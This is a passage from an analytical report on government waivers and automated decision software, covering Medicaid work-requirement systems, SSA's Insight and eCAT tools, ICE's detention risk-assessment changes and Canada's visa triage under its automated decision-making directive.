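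### Who checks the exceptions

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) studies the power these waivers depend on, and uses "unrule" for any government decision that lifts or limits a legal obligation. A *carveout* is an exception for a whole category, usually written into the rule itself, while a *dispensation* excuses a particular person or organisation. A section 1902(e)(14)(A) waiver for one state is a dispensation.

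A search of federal statutes and regulations found roughly one word that lifts an obligation, such as "waive" or "exempt", for every five or six that impose one. This measure is crude, because one exemption can matter more than a hundred minor duties, but it shows that exceptions are a routine part of federal law.

They argue that American law controls these exceptions too weakly. A company has a reason to sue when an agency imposes a duty on it, and can easily show that the duty affects it. If the agency lifts the duty, the company has no reason to complain, while the people harmed by the decision may each lose very little and may struggle to prove the kind of individual injury that federal courts require. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have also generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

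The argument is mostly about businesses, but it partly fits Medicaid. A lenient waiver benefits the state and the people who stay insured. If it also keeps ineligible people enrolled, taxpayers bear the cost, and an individual taxpayer is unlikely to challenge it. Universal Credit claimants had a much stronger reason to sue for an exception, because each was losing money.

Coglianese and colleagues want agencies to publish lists of the dispensations they grant, possibly with independent audits to check that the lists are complete. They also recommend studying later how agencies used the dispensations. CMS does well on the first point because it has a public page, *COVID-19 PHE Unwinding Section 1902(e)(14)(A) Waiver Approvals*. It also required states to keep reporting renewal outcomes after the original requirement expired in June 2024.

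An auditor could check whether a waiver worked by sampling people whom a state had renewed under it and counting how many were still eligible. A list of approvals doesn't show this, and the results would help CMS decide which measures to keep. The number of waivers is also useful evidence, because if 50 states and territories need relief from the rules on automatic renewal, those rules probably need changing.

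Waivers can also make life harder for individuals. Coglianese and colleagues point out that CMS had tried to use a different waiver power, section 1115 of the same act, to let states make Medicaid conditional on having a job. Congress has now made that a national requirement.

### Automated checks for work requirements

The 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer, generally for 80 hours a month, from January 2027. It applies to the nearly 20 million people covered by the expansions that most states have adopted for low-income adults. States will have to renew their eligibility twice a year instead of once.

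For each adult, a state must determine whether an exemption applies and, if not, whether the person has done enough work or other qualifying activity. The law requires states to use existing data where possible before asking for documents, as they do in other renewals. Payroll data often shows wages but not hours, so people can also qualify with a monthly income of at least 80 times the federal minimum wage, or $580. Software can check this income automatically for people with a regular employer, but it will have more trouble with people who volunteer or do cash jobs.

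Exemptions, such as the one for people who are "medically frail", may be harder to automate. A state can search its records of past treatment for signs of serious illness, but it may have no records for a new applicant or for someone who is ill and has avoided doctors. An empty search result doesn't prove that a person is healthy, just as a missing return flight did not prove that a British parent had emigrated.

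CMS published the detailed rule in June 2026, only seven months before the deadline. The rule upended months of state work on eligibility systems, according to *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026). Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026) gives an estimated average cost of $15 million per state. In July, NAMD (2026) listed the medical frailty exemption among its priorities for technical help from CMS, along with changes to eligibility systems and faster access to data through a federal hub.

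The hub could save states from building dozens of separate connections. It could also lead to another shared error, because a mistake in one federal data source might reach every state that relies on it.

### Six months without terminations

On 13 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that use it must still check whether people meet the work requirement, but they can delay denying or ending coverage for those who have not shown that they meet it, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). In Coglianese and colleagues' terms, this is a carveout because it suspends enforcement for a category of people over a fixed period.

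States have until 11 December to decide whether to take the extra time. By 24 November about a dozen had said they would, ABC News reported. They included California and Connecticut (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Iowa, which had chosen to start on 1 December, said it would not delay. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement altogether.

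A Conduent executive told reporters that many states were ready, but that some were vulnerable because of decades-old systems or outdated plans. Food assistance gives some reason for concern. The 2025 law also widened SNAP's work requirement, and the number of people using the programme in Arizona has since fallen by about half. State officials attributed the drop to difficulties in putting the new requirements in place. Arizona is an extreme case. The national fall was 14%, and some of that was an expected result of the stricter rules.

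The hold harmless period lets states test their software on real people without taking away their insurance. To do so, a state should record everyone the system would have removed, then have staff contact a random sample to find out how many were working or exempt. If the state merely waits until July, it will start terminations with the same software faults it would have had in January.

CMS could give all states a common set of fictional households to run through their software, as it did in 2023, but this time before anyone loses coverage. One household should have two adults, one medically frail and the other subject to the work requirement, to check that the system still makes a separate decision for each person.

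## US disability claims and immigration detention: policy set in software

States that wrongly ended people's Medicaid coverage learned of the fault from a federal regulator. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal disability benefits, found mistakes itself by recording why its appeals body sent decisions back. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants, also recorded disagreements, in this case between its officers and their software. It adjusted the software to agree with the officers, and in June 2017 it removed the option of recommending release. ICE made this change through a software setting rather than a published rule, which raises the question of when American law requires an agency to consult the public before changing its code.

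### Recording why decisions came back

A disability claim can go through five stages. A state examiner makes the first determination on SSA's behalf. A claimant who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by SSA's Appeals Council, and can finally go to federal court. The Council and the courts can remand a case, which means sending it back for a new decision.

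For decades SSA learned little from these remands. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that Council members saw the same errors year after year but had no figures to prove it. Quality reviewers read small random samples and wrote reports that hardly changed anything. Most judges never heard what the reviewers thought of their decisions.

SSA found the solution partly by accident. It had planned to replace the Council with a new board, and its programmers had built electronic forms for recording what the board found in each decision. When a new commissioner cut back the plan, the programmers adapted the forms for the Council, which began using them in March 2008.

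The forms are based on a decision tree. Council members mapped SSA's policies into the steps a judge should follow to reach each of about 2,000 possible outcomes. The tree doesn't determine the judge's conclusion, but it shows when the judge has skipped a step. The forms contain more than 500 questions, and reviewers answer the ones that apply to the case. The reason for a remand was therefore recorded as an entry that staff could count, as well as in the text of the order.

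From 2009 the Council also recorded why courts sent cases back. Decisions in a claimant's favour were harder to check because hardly anyone appeals against them, so a new division began reviewing random samples of unappealed decisions, between 3,500 and 7,100 a year. If an error affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 3,500 has about a 97% chance of including at least one instance, compared with 18% for a sample of 200.

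### Training or a new policy?

The counts helped SSA tell whether judges needed training or a policy was unclear. Training was probably needed when a few judges kept making an error that others avoided, and the policy was probably unclear when nearly every judge made it. The Council looked for unclear policies with heat maps, tables that use colour to show where errors are most common.

The Council began writing training modules for individual judges, one for each common error. By 2012 it had identified 170 types of error. Judges received the modules through an internal program that already showed them how their work compared with their colleagues'. The Council also began training its own new analysts with practice on real case files rather than lectures, and found that they became proficient in about five months instead of eighteen.

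One policy problem concerned "treating sources", the claimant's own doctors. In the 2010 fiscal year, courts most often remanded cases because a judge had rejected a treating source's opinion without properly explaining why. This made up 15.7% of all the reasons in the Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA*. The Council's most common reason was poor evaluation of a claimant's mental limitations, at 6.3%, according to the Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs*. If the agency had counted only its own reviewers' objections, it would have underestimated the problem with doctors' opinions.

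SSA asked the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, for advice on this and other policies. In 2013 the Conference recommended replacing the rule that could give a treating doctor's opinion controlling weight with a more flexible one. It also said SSA should make the change through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before adopting it.

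SSA was better at learning from errors than at correcting them. When the data showed an unusual pattern, such as a judge who allowed far more claims than others, attorneys examined 60 or more of the decisions and reported to senior managers. The reviews took place after the deadline for reopening cases on the Council's own initiative, so the decisions normally stood even if they were wrong. This protected claimants from losing benefits they had already been awarded and made it harder for managers to pressure a judge by overturning particular decisions. But if the files showed that a judge had wrongly refused people, those people did not automatically get a new decision.

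### Did the decisions get better?

Ray and Lubbers report "dramatic gains" in productivity and quality. The remand figures are mixed:

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Council remands, as a share of its decisions | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court remands, relative to new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

The Council's own rate fell by about a third, but this could mean that judges made fewer errors or that reviewers found fewer. Between 2011 and 2013, the Council increased the number of requests completed per employee from about 100 to 146, and people working that much faster may miss more errors. Ray, a senior appeals judge, also helped build the system.

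Courts are a more independent check. Their remand rate fell by a quarter up to 2013, then regained most of that drop in a single year. The rate divides each year's remands by the new cases filed that year, although many remands concern older cases, so one jump may not mean much. Even so, the court figures provide little evidence of a lasting improvement.

SSA's inspector general found some better evidence in a review of judges who decided and approved unusually many claims. The share of their decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. But SSA had also started monitoring such judges and restricting their caseloads, so training was not the only possible cause.

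### Insight, a checker for draft decisions

The Council's staff later wrote a program called Insight that checks the text of a judge's decision for errors. It extracts facts and findings, such as whether the judge considered an impairment severe, and flags possible contradictions or departures from policy. Each flag links to the relevant policy, and a person decides whether the problem is real. The program also does some clerical work, such as calculating the claimant's age and the deadline for an appeal.

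Analysts at the Council began testing Insight in January 2017. Hearing offices, where staff draft decisions for judges, started using it that September. They hoped to catch errors before a decision went out, which would be better for claimants than a remand a year or more later.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports a study of about 50,000 cases at the Council. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and finished 4.7 days sooner. Council adjudicators returned 12.6% of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the others.

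These differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so in 55% to 60% of cases. Careful analysts may have been more eager to try it, or analysts may have used it mainly on cases that suited it. SSA could have determined whether Insight caused the differences by randomly assigning cases to be reviewed with or without it, as Douglas County did with its child-protection score.

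The auditors could not tell whether Insight had improved anything in the hearing offices. SSA had counted how often people used it and which flags appeared, but had not compared decisions drafted with and without it or tracked remands. Its published plan said that Insight should reduce remands. When the auditors asked about this, SSA replied that too many other things affected remands for it to guarantee a reduction. SSA could reasonably decline to guarantee a reduction, but it should still have measured the result it had promised. By then it had spent more than $3.4 million on the program.

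A survey suggests that Insight helped reviewers more than writers. About 37% of users at the Council said it made them faster, compared with 10% in hearing offices, where 23% said it slowed them down. One user said most of the feedback came after the draft was complete, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of it.

The accuracy of the flags also matters because people may treat them as the agency's view of the law. An internal study found two flags to be more than 86% accurate, but a fifth of the users surveyed did not find the flags accurate. Experts at the Council wrote the flags, and SSA's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had never reviewed them. If a flag was based on a misreading of policy, Insight would have spread the error to every hearing office. The auditors recommended a policy review and proper measures of success, and SSA agreed.

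Hearing offices required Insight only for decisions that were fully in the claimant's favour, although they planned to extend the requirement to refusals. The Council's random samples had also consisted mostly of awards. One reason to check awards first is that claimants can appeal against refusals themselves, but some people who are wrongly refused give up, and checks that concentrate on awards will miss them.

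### A blocked route in eCAT

SSA's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) guided state examiners while they were deciding claims, whereas Insight advised people who had already reached a decision. eCAT was meant to make sure that examiners considered every relevant policy. SSA began introducing it in 2009, and the agency's Office of the Inspector General reported in 2011 that it was in use almost everywhere except Texas.

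Examiners have to answer up to five questions in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
2. Is there a severe medical impairment?
3. Is it serious enough to match SSA's list of disabling conditions?
4. If not, can the claimant still do their previous work?
5. If not, can they do any other work, given their age, education and experience?

eCAT took examiners through these steps on a series of screens and produced a standard document explaining the result. In Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the data scientist Eli Talbert argues that such a program can make policy. His main example is an SSA notice called Administrative Message 14056, which accompanied version 9.0 of eCAT. SSA had changed the program so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular rule, number 204.00, to "direct" a determination.

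At the fifth step, SSA uses a set of rules that combine a person's physical capacity with age, education and experience. When a rule directs a determination, it decides the case. When it serves only as a framework, the examiner must also consider limitations that the rule leaves out. Rule 204.00 covers people who are strong enough for heavy work. Someone with severe depression might be able to lift heavy boxes but unable to concentrate or get along with colleagues, so the rule cannot determine whether that person can hold a job.

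SSA's operating manual makes the same distinction (Social Security Administration, 2024). It states that the rule "cannot direct a determination" and gives the example of a 35-year-old with depression whom an examiner can find disabled while using the rule as a framework. On that reading, the software stopped examiners from making a mistake and mostly protected people with mental health conditions.

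Talbert presents the change as SSA adjusting how a legal standard worked in practice without amending the regulation. That is accurate, but it would also be true of any software update that stopped staff from breaking the rules. The change was new policy only if the route it blocked had been lawful. The manual dates from ten years after the message, so it does not prove what the policy was in 2014, but the word "inadvertently" suggests that SSA already regarded this use of the rule as an error.

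eCAT also left room for reasoning that its screens did not provide for. Examiners wrote their own analysis in a section of the explanation, according to instructions from the Social Security Administration (2024) on people who do not follow prescribed treatment. And a refused claimant could get a new decision from a judge, who was not using eCAT.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has since replaced eCAT, which no longer exists according to *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, an internal SSA message archived in September 2024. Talbert writes about eCAT in the present tense, but the question he raises applies equally to its replacement.

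### How ICE's software recommended detention

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment is a better example of policy made through software because it affected people's liberty and ICE changed what the tool could recommend. Koulish and Evans (2022) write that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, intended the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might abscond or pose a danger. ICE piloted the tool in Baltimore and Washington in 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013.

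The most detailed account of how it worked comes from Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*. It used hand-written rules and hundreds of pieces of information:

1. An officer recorded any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for someone's care.
2. The software checked ICE's databases to see whether the law made detention mandatory.
3. It rated the person's danger to the public as low, medium or high, mainly from their criminal record.
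4. It rated the risk of flight in the same way, mainly from the person's answers in an interview.
5. It combined these ratings into a recommendation: release, detention with the possibility of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". (Bond is a payment that lets someone leave detention while their case continues.)
6. The officer agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

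The software left out factors that could matter a great deal, including how long someone had lived legally in the country and whether they had a good chance of being allowed to stay. Homeland Security officials acknowledged this from the start and expected supervisors to make up for it.

Mandatory detention laws also limited what any risk score could achieve. The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* describes research by Mark Noferi and Robert Koulish, who argued that these laws kept the tool from working in most cases. But ICE also detained many people it could have released, including 63% of those who had a special vulnerability and were not subject to mandatory detention.

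For people in the second group, the first decision often stood. They could ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but they had to request the hearing themselves, often without a lawyer. Since 2001, judges had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings. ICE did not show the software's result to the judge, the migrant or the migrant's lawyer.

This secrecy hid at least one plain legal error. Congress had left charges related to domestic violence out of the mandatory detention law, but the software treated people facing deportation on those charges as subject to it. ICE then told them they were not entitled to a hearing. Evans and Koulish found the error in records they obtained through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. Homeland Security had at first replied that it had no documents on how the tool calculated risk.

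### Scores that followed the officers

ICE supervisors did not have to follow the software's recommendations, and during the rollout ICE told them to override any that conflicted with local detention policy. Supervisors and their officers often did so. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a Homeland Security review that found staff overrode nearly 22% of recommendations in the first year. The software made no recommendation in almost 20% of cases.

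ICE responded by changing the software. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions in the records, and these were the main changes up to 2017:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | New scores and thresholds, which moved some people from low to medium risk |
| February 2015 | Date of entry replaced nearly all the factors used to assess the risk of flight |
| 2015 | No more recommendations of bond |
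| 5 June 2017 | No more recommendations of release, and far fewer referrals to supervisors |

The third entry comes from records that the civil liberties group NYCLU obtained through its own lawsuit, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Another change affected people rated medium for both danger and flight risk. The software at first left their cases to a supervisor, but later recommended detaining them without bond.

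After the 2014 changes, the override rate fell to 7.6%. The software's recommendations matched staff decisions more often, but its assessments were not necessarily more accurate. ICE could have achieved the same fall with software that only predicted each supervisor's decision.

*The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, compared how often staff disagreed with low-risk and high-risk ratings across versions of the software. When the gap was larger, the next version tended to score people more harshly. The software was supposed to restrain officers who detained too readily, but their objections were making it more severe.

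SSA also used disagreement as information. When a reviewer and a judge disagreed, it could check the law and its own policies to find out which of them was right, or whether the policy was unclear. To test its risk scores, ICE would instead have had to follow people after release, see how many missed hearings or committed crimes, and compare the results with the scores. Evans and Koulish requested any evidence that supported the choice of factors, their weights or the later changes, and received none.

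The February 2015 version used the date of entry to reflect the Obama administration's decision to make recent arrivals a priority for deportation. The change had little to do with risk. A government can set such priorities, but calling the result a "flight risk" score gave supervisors the false impression that it measured how likely someone was to abscond.

### The end of "release"

Early in 2017, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting migrants go while their cases continue. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that Homeland Security later confirmed it had removed the release recommendation to align ICE's processes with the order. From 5 June, the software could recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. An officer who wanted to release someone had to go against the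 recommendation.

Talbert cites an estimate from *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) that the change halved releases, from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. These figures include both outright release and release on bond. ICE was using the software for at least 350,000 people a year, so the drop, if it lasted, could mean more than 17,000 fewer people released each year.

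Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and after a sudden change while allowing for any existing trend. People arrested on 2 June should have been much like those arrested on 8 June, so a sharp drop in releases between those dates probably came from the software.

The adjustment for existing trends matters because officers were already becoming stricter. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York City area, found that they had begun to depart from release recommendations in February 2017. A simple comparison of 2016 with 2018 would have included that change in the software's estimated effect.

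Even before June, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations but almost no detention recommendations. After the change, they disagreed with detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The following table shows how releases could halve, using invented numbers that fit these findings.

| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
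|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 27 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Detain | 63 | 1 | 91 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 |

In this example, officers release about 3% of the people whom the software recommends detaining, up from about 2%. These releases are still far too few to replace the four that used to follow a release recommendation.

The table also shows that ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds on the same day, which could explain some of the drop in releases. Hausman also could not separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the new recommendations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the June 2017 changes together halved releases, but not that removing one option did so by itself.

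The data also contained no information on race, nationality or other personal characteristics, so he could not tell whether the change affected some groups more than others. The method measures the effect around the date of the change, so it provides less evidence about the effect a year later, when officers and supervisors might have adapted.

Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed recommendations to detain so closely because they answered to supervisors. Criminal court judges are more independent, and in one study he cites, they overrode more than half of such recommendations.

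### The case for public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act is the main law on how US federal agencies make rules. Talbert's argument that it should cover some software changes goes roughly like this:

1. An agency must usually invite public comment before it adopts a rule with binding effect.
2. Courts look at whether a policy binds officials in practice, and it can do so without an explicit command.
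3. Mandatory software can bind officials by removing a choice that the law allows or making it much harder to reach.
4. The agency sets this limit before anyone opens a file, and the person handling the case cannot change it. That makes it a general rule, unlike a policy that develops through decisions in individual cases.
5. Some software changes are therefore rules in substance, and the agency should invite comment on them first.

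The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises. Talbert cites no ruling that has applied this reasoning to a software setting, so the argument extends existing law.

Talbert proposes a test with three conditions to keep his argument from covering every update. First, officials must be required to use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests. Second, its design must limit, across many cases, lines of reasoning that the law permits. Third, the results must form part of the official record that courts review. He includes this last condition because a judge who reads a record produced by such a system may not realise that an option was missing.

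Neither of his own examples clearly passes:

| Condition | eCAT and Rule 204.00 | ICE and "release" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, with protected interests at stake | Yes | Yes |
| Limits reasoning that the law permits | Probably not, since SSA policy forbids the blocked use of the rule | Arguably, though officers could still release people |
| Forms part of the record for review | Yes, although a judge writes a new decision after a hearing | No, since ICE kept the result from immigration judges |

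The third condition is the weak part of the test. Talbert calls it the main limit on the argument's scope, but it would excuse ICE for keeping the software's output secret. A constraint is even harder to challenge when it is missing from the record. The condition would make more sense if it depended on whether the people affected, and the judges who review their cases, could find out about the constraint. If they could not, the case for public notice would be stronger.

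### Is it only procedure?

The act exempts rules about an agency's organisation and procedure from public comment. Much of what eCAT did, such as ordering its screens and laying out its explanations, fits this exemption. An agency that had to consult the public before changing these would rarely improve them.

ICE could not easily rely on the same exemption for the June 2017 change, which left the steps of the process largely as they were but deliberately shifted the outcome towards detention. Talbert's test is whether the design contains a substantive judgement, and a decision that no migrant is ever suitable for a release recommendation clearly is one.

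Scoring changes are harder to classify. Raising the points for an offence doesn't remove any option, but it can move thousands of people from one recommendation to another. Talbert would leave out threshold adjustments that do not materially affect outcomes. That is sensible, but somebody must then estimate the effect before the change goes live. An agency can do this by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and counting how many recommendations differ.

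### Officers could still say no

ICE's better defence is that its officers kept the legal power to release people. The act also exempts general statements of policy, which set out what the agency prefers but leave officials free to decide otherwise. ICE could describe the software's output as advice of this kind.

Hausman's results count against this defence, because officers almost never departed from a recommendation to detain, and supervisors increasingly overruled them when they did. But about 5% of people were still released, half as many as before, so the software did not determine every outcome. Low override rates can also have other causes, as the child-protection studies showed. Some officers may have wanted to detain people anyway, and those who did not may have been responding more to the president's order than to the software's recommendation.

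On balance, the evidence supports treating the June 2017 software change as binding in practice. Officers had the same legal powers on 4 June and 6 June, and the order was already in force, yet releases fell sharply when the software changed. This wouldn't be true of every advisory system. Douglas County's child-protection teams formed their own view before they looked at the score, and the score changed few of their decisions.

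### Urgent repairs

Public comment often takes many months, and some software faults need to be corrected sooner. ICE's error about domestic violence charges was wrongly denying people a hearing. Correcting it could have changed outcomes for many of them, so a test based only on the size of the effect would have required ICE to consult the public before complying with the statute. The eCAT change raises the same problem if SSA was only preventing examiners from misusing a rule.

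A better test would also depend on why the outcomes change. If the old version contradicted a statute or regulation, the agency should fix it immediately and publish what it did. If the law allowed both the old and new results, the agency is choosing between them and should normally ask for comments first. The act already allows exceptions for good cause, and an agency can put a rule into effect immediately and take comments afterwards, as CMS did with its Medicaid work requirements.

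Agencies would be tempted to call every change a correction. Australia's employment department mistakenly believed that its software matched the amended law. Publishing the reason for each change and how many past cases would have come out differently would at least give outsiders something to check. Talbert asks for less in routine cases. He wants agencies to disclose which options their systems block, how the systems order evidence and what they put into the official record, but not the source code.

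Internal rules of the kind Haim describes could require much of this without a lawsuit, but they would have done little to restrain ICE, whose leadership wanted the change. Public comment might not have stopped the change either, since an agency can go ahead despite objections. But ICE would have had to explain publicly why people with a low risk of absconding or causing harm should no longer be recommended for release, and opponents could have challenged that explanation in court before the policy had affected thousands of people.

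Engstrom and Ho (2019) consider rulemaking alongside other forms of oversight, including a specialist board and "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency keeps deciding some cases without the software to compare the results. ICE could have had officers assess a random sample of migrants without seeing any recommendation. The agency would then have known how much of the fall in releases came from its software, without anyone having to sue for the records.

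## Canada's visa triage: officers' rules and impact levels

Canada's immigration department limited its visa software to favourable findings, nearly the reverse of ICE's decision to remove "release" from the recommendations its software could make. The Canadian software can find that someone meets the eligibility requirements for a visit, but only an officer can refuse a visa. Canada's government-wide Directive on Automated Decision-Making also requires departments to score the risks of such software and publish the result before using it.

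Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses the software for temporary resident visas, which cover tourism, business trips and family visits. IRCC began in 2018 with a pilot on online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that by 2020 the department was running three such systems, including one for online applications from India. On 24 January 2022, IRCC announced that it would use the method for all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

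### How an application moves through the system

Two separate questions decide a visa application. Eligibility is about the visit, for example whether the applicant has enough money and will leave on time. Admissibility is about whether the law bars the person from Canada, for instance because of a criminal record. The software makes findings only on eligibility:

1. It applies a set of rules to the application. Officers wrote some of the rules, and a statistical model derived others from past decisions.
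2. It places the application in a tier according to how complex it seems.
3. If the application is routine, it can record that the applicant is eligible.
4. It sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers without a finding.
5. An officer checks the admissibility of the routine applicants, assesses the others in full, and makes the final decision in every case.

Routine applicants include some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). An officer who comes across new information about a routine applicant can reconsider that person's eligibility.

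IRCC does not show officers the software's analysis or tell them which rules it applied, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system's official documents and applicants' online discussions. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of automation bias. Officers have no score to defer to, but an officer who receives a file with eligibility already settled knows that the software classified it as routine, and one who gets only difficult files may work out why.

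### Rules learned from past decisions

The model is a decision tree. It divides past applications by one question after another until it reaches groups in which officers nearly always decided the same way. The same questions then sort each new application into one of these groups, and anyone with access to the tree can trace its path.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method in 2018 and called it "excellent, simple and clear". It also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

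The reviewers also looked at how IRCC dealt with the small number of refusals in its data. Suppose officers had approved 90,000 applications and refused 10,000. A model that predicted approval every time would be right in 90% of cases without having learned to distinguish refusals from approvals. One remedy is under-sampling, which here would mean training the model on all 10,000 refusals and 10,000 randomly chosen approvals.

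Under-sampling distorts the model's percentages. If one group in the training data contains 950 approvals and 50 refusals, its approval rate appears to be 95%. The full data would contain about nine times as many approvals for that group, so the real rate is

8,550 ÷ (8,550 + 50) ≈ 99.4%

Whoever decides which groups are safe enough for automatic findings needs to use the second figure.

Analysts check a model like this by comparing its predictions with past decisions kept out of the training data. The reviewers examined IRCC's test and validation samples, endorsed its plan to retrain the models every three months, and recommended monitoring the settings used for retraining. IRCC also reports that it tests for bias and logs changes and overrides. It has not published many of the documents behind these statements, so outsiders often don't know what the checks found.

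These tests can miss a weakness in retraining. Officers normally don't decide eligibility themselves once the software has found an applicant eligible, so a new model trained on those files would partly learn from the old model's findings. IRCC could avoid this by having officers fully assess a random share of routine applications, without telling them which ones. This would also reveal applicants the software had wrongly found eligible.

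### How the Directive scores a system

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, introduced the Directive in 2019. Departments have had to comply since April 2020. The Directive is formal policy but not a statute. It covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so leaving the final decision to an officer does not exempt a system. The senior official in charge of the programme, an assistant deputy minister, is normally responsible for compliance.

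Departments first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages those risks, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points (62 or more) can take 15% off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

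The table shows the main duties in the 2023 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | People take part in the process and make the final decision | Same as Level III |
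| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | Published for common results | Given to each person refused | Given to each person refused | Given to each person refused |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

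Oddly, questions about the system's impact on people and the environment account for only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach 31%, which is Level II. In practice it would also score points on other questions, but it would need 34 points from them to reach Level III, where a person has to make the final decision.

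The 15% discount for good safeguards can also lower the impact level. A score of 95 risk points, or 56%, is Level III. The discount reduces it to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. This can remove the requirement for a human decision, although good safeguards do deserve some credit.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied how its software affects a particular group could therefore score lower than one that has studied this and found a problem. It would be safer to give an unknown answer the highest score until the department has evidence.

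### What Level II requires for visas

Visa triage is at impact Level II, according to IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023), a reply to questions from parliament. Level II covers roughly 44 to 84 points on the current scale. The assessment questionnaire assigns points to individual answers. For example, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from a similar assessment for work permits, shows zero points for a project already at the implementation stage.

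IRCC answered that the visa triage system used personal information from several sources but was not difficult to explain. IRCC rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because, it said, the system only sorts applications, makes only positive findings automatically, and follows the immigration rules.

Those answers and the rest of the questionnaire put the system at Level II, which determined IRCC's duties. IRCC had to publish an expert review, analyse how the system might affect different groups, post a plain-language notice that it was using automation, and give staff documentation. It also had to explain each refusal and tell applicants how to challenge it.

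IRCC chose to leave refusals to officers, which Level II did not require, and then cited that safeguard as a reason for a low impact rating. Under the Directive alone, IRCC could let the software refuse people if the department completed a new assessment and the system stayed at Level II. The new answers would presumably score higher, but one or two changed answers might not move the system up a level, because impact questions are worth 2.6 points each on average and Level II spans about 40 points.

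The peer review is the weakest part of the file. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record states that the 2018 review predates the Directive and does not cover everything the Directive requires. At the time, IRCC was testing the software on online applications from China. The low share of refusals that the reviewers discussed may not hold for other countries, and the same rules could be less accurate there. Amendments in 2023 gave existing systems until 25 April 2024 to meet the updated requirements, including those on peer review. The 2026 study by Das and colleagues still relied on the Council's review.

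### Reassessment after a change

Canadian departments must review, approve and update a system's impact assessment on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. After a significant modification, they must do a new assessment to determine whether further duties apply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Britain's HMRC, by contrast, did not have to report changes it made after its Child Benefit pilot.

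Extending visa triage to the whole world was a change of scope. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the assessment's release date as 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced the extension. This met the requirement to publish before launch but left outsiders almost no time to comment.

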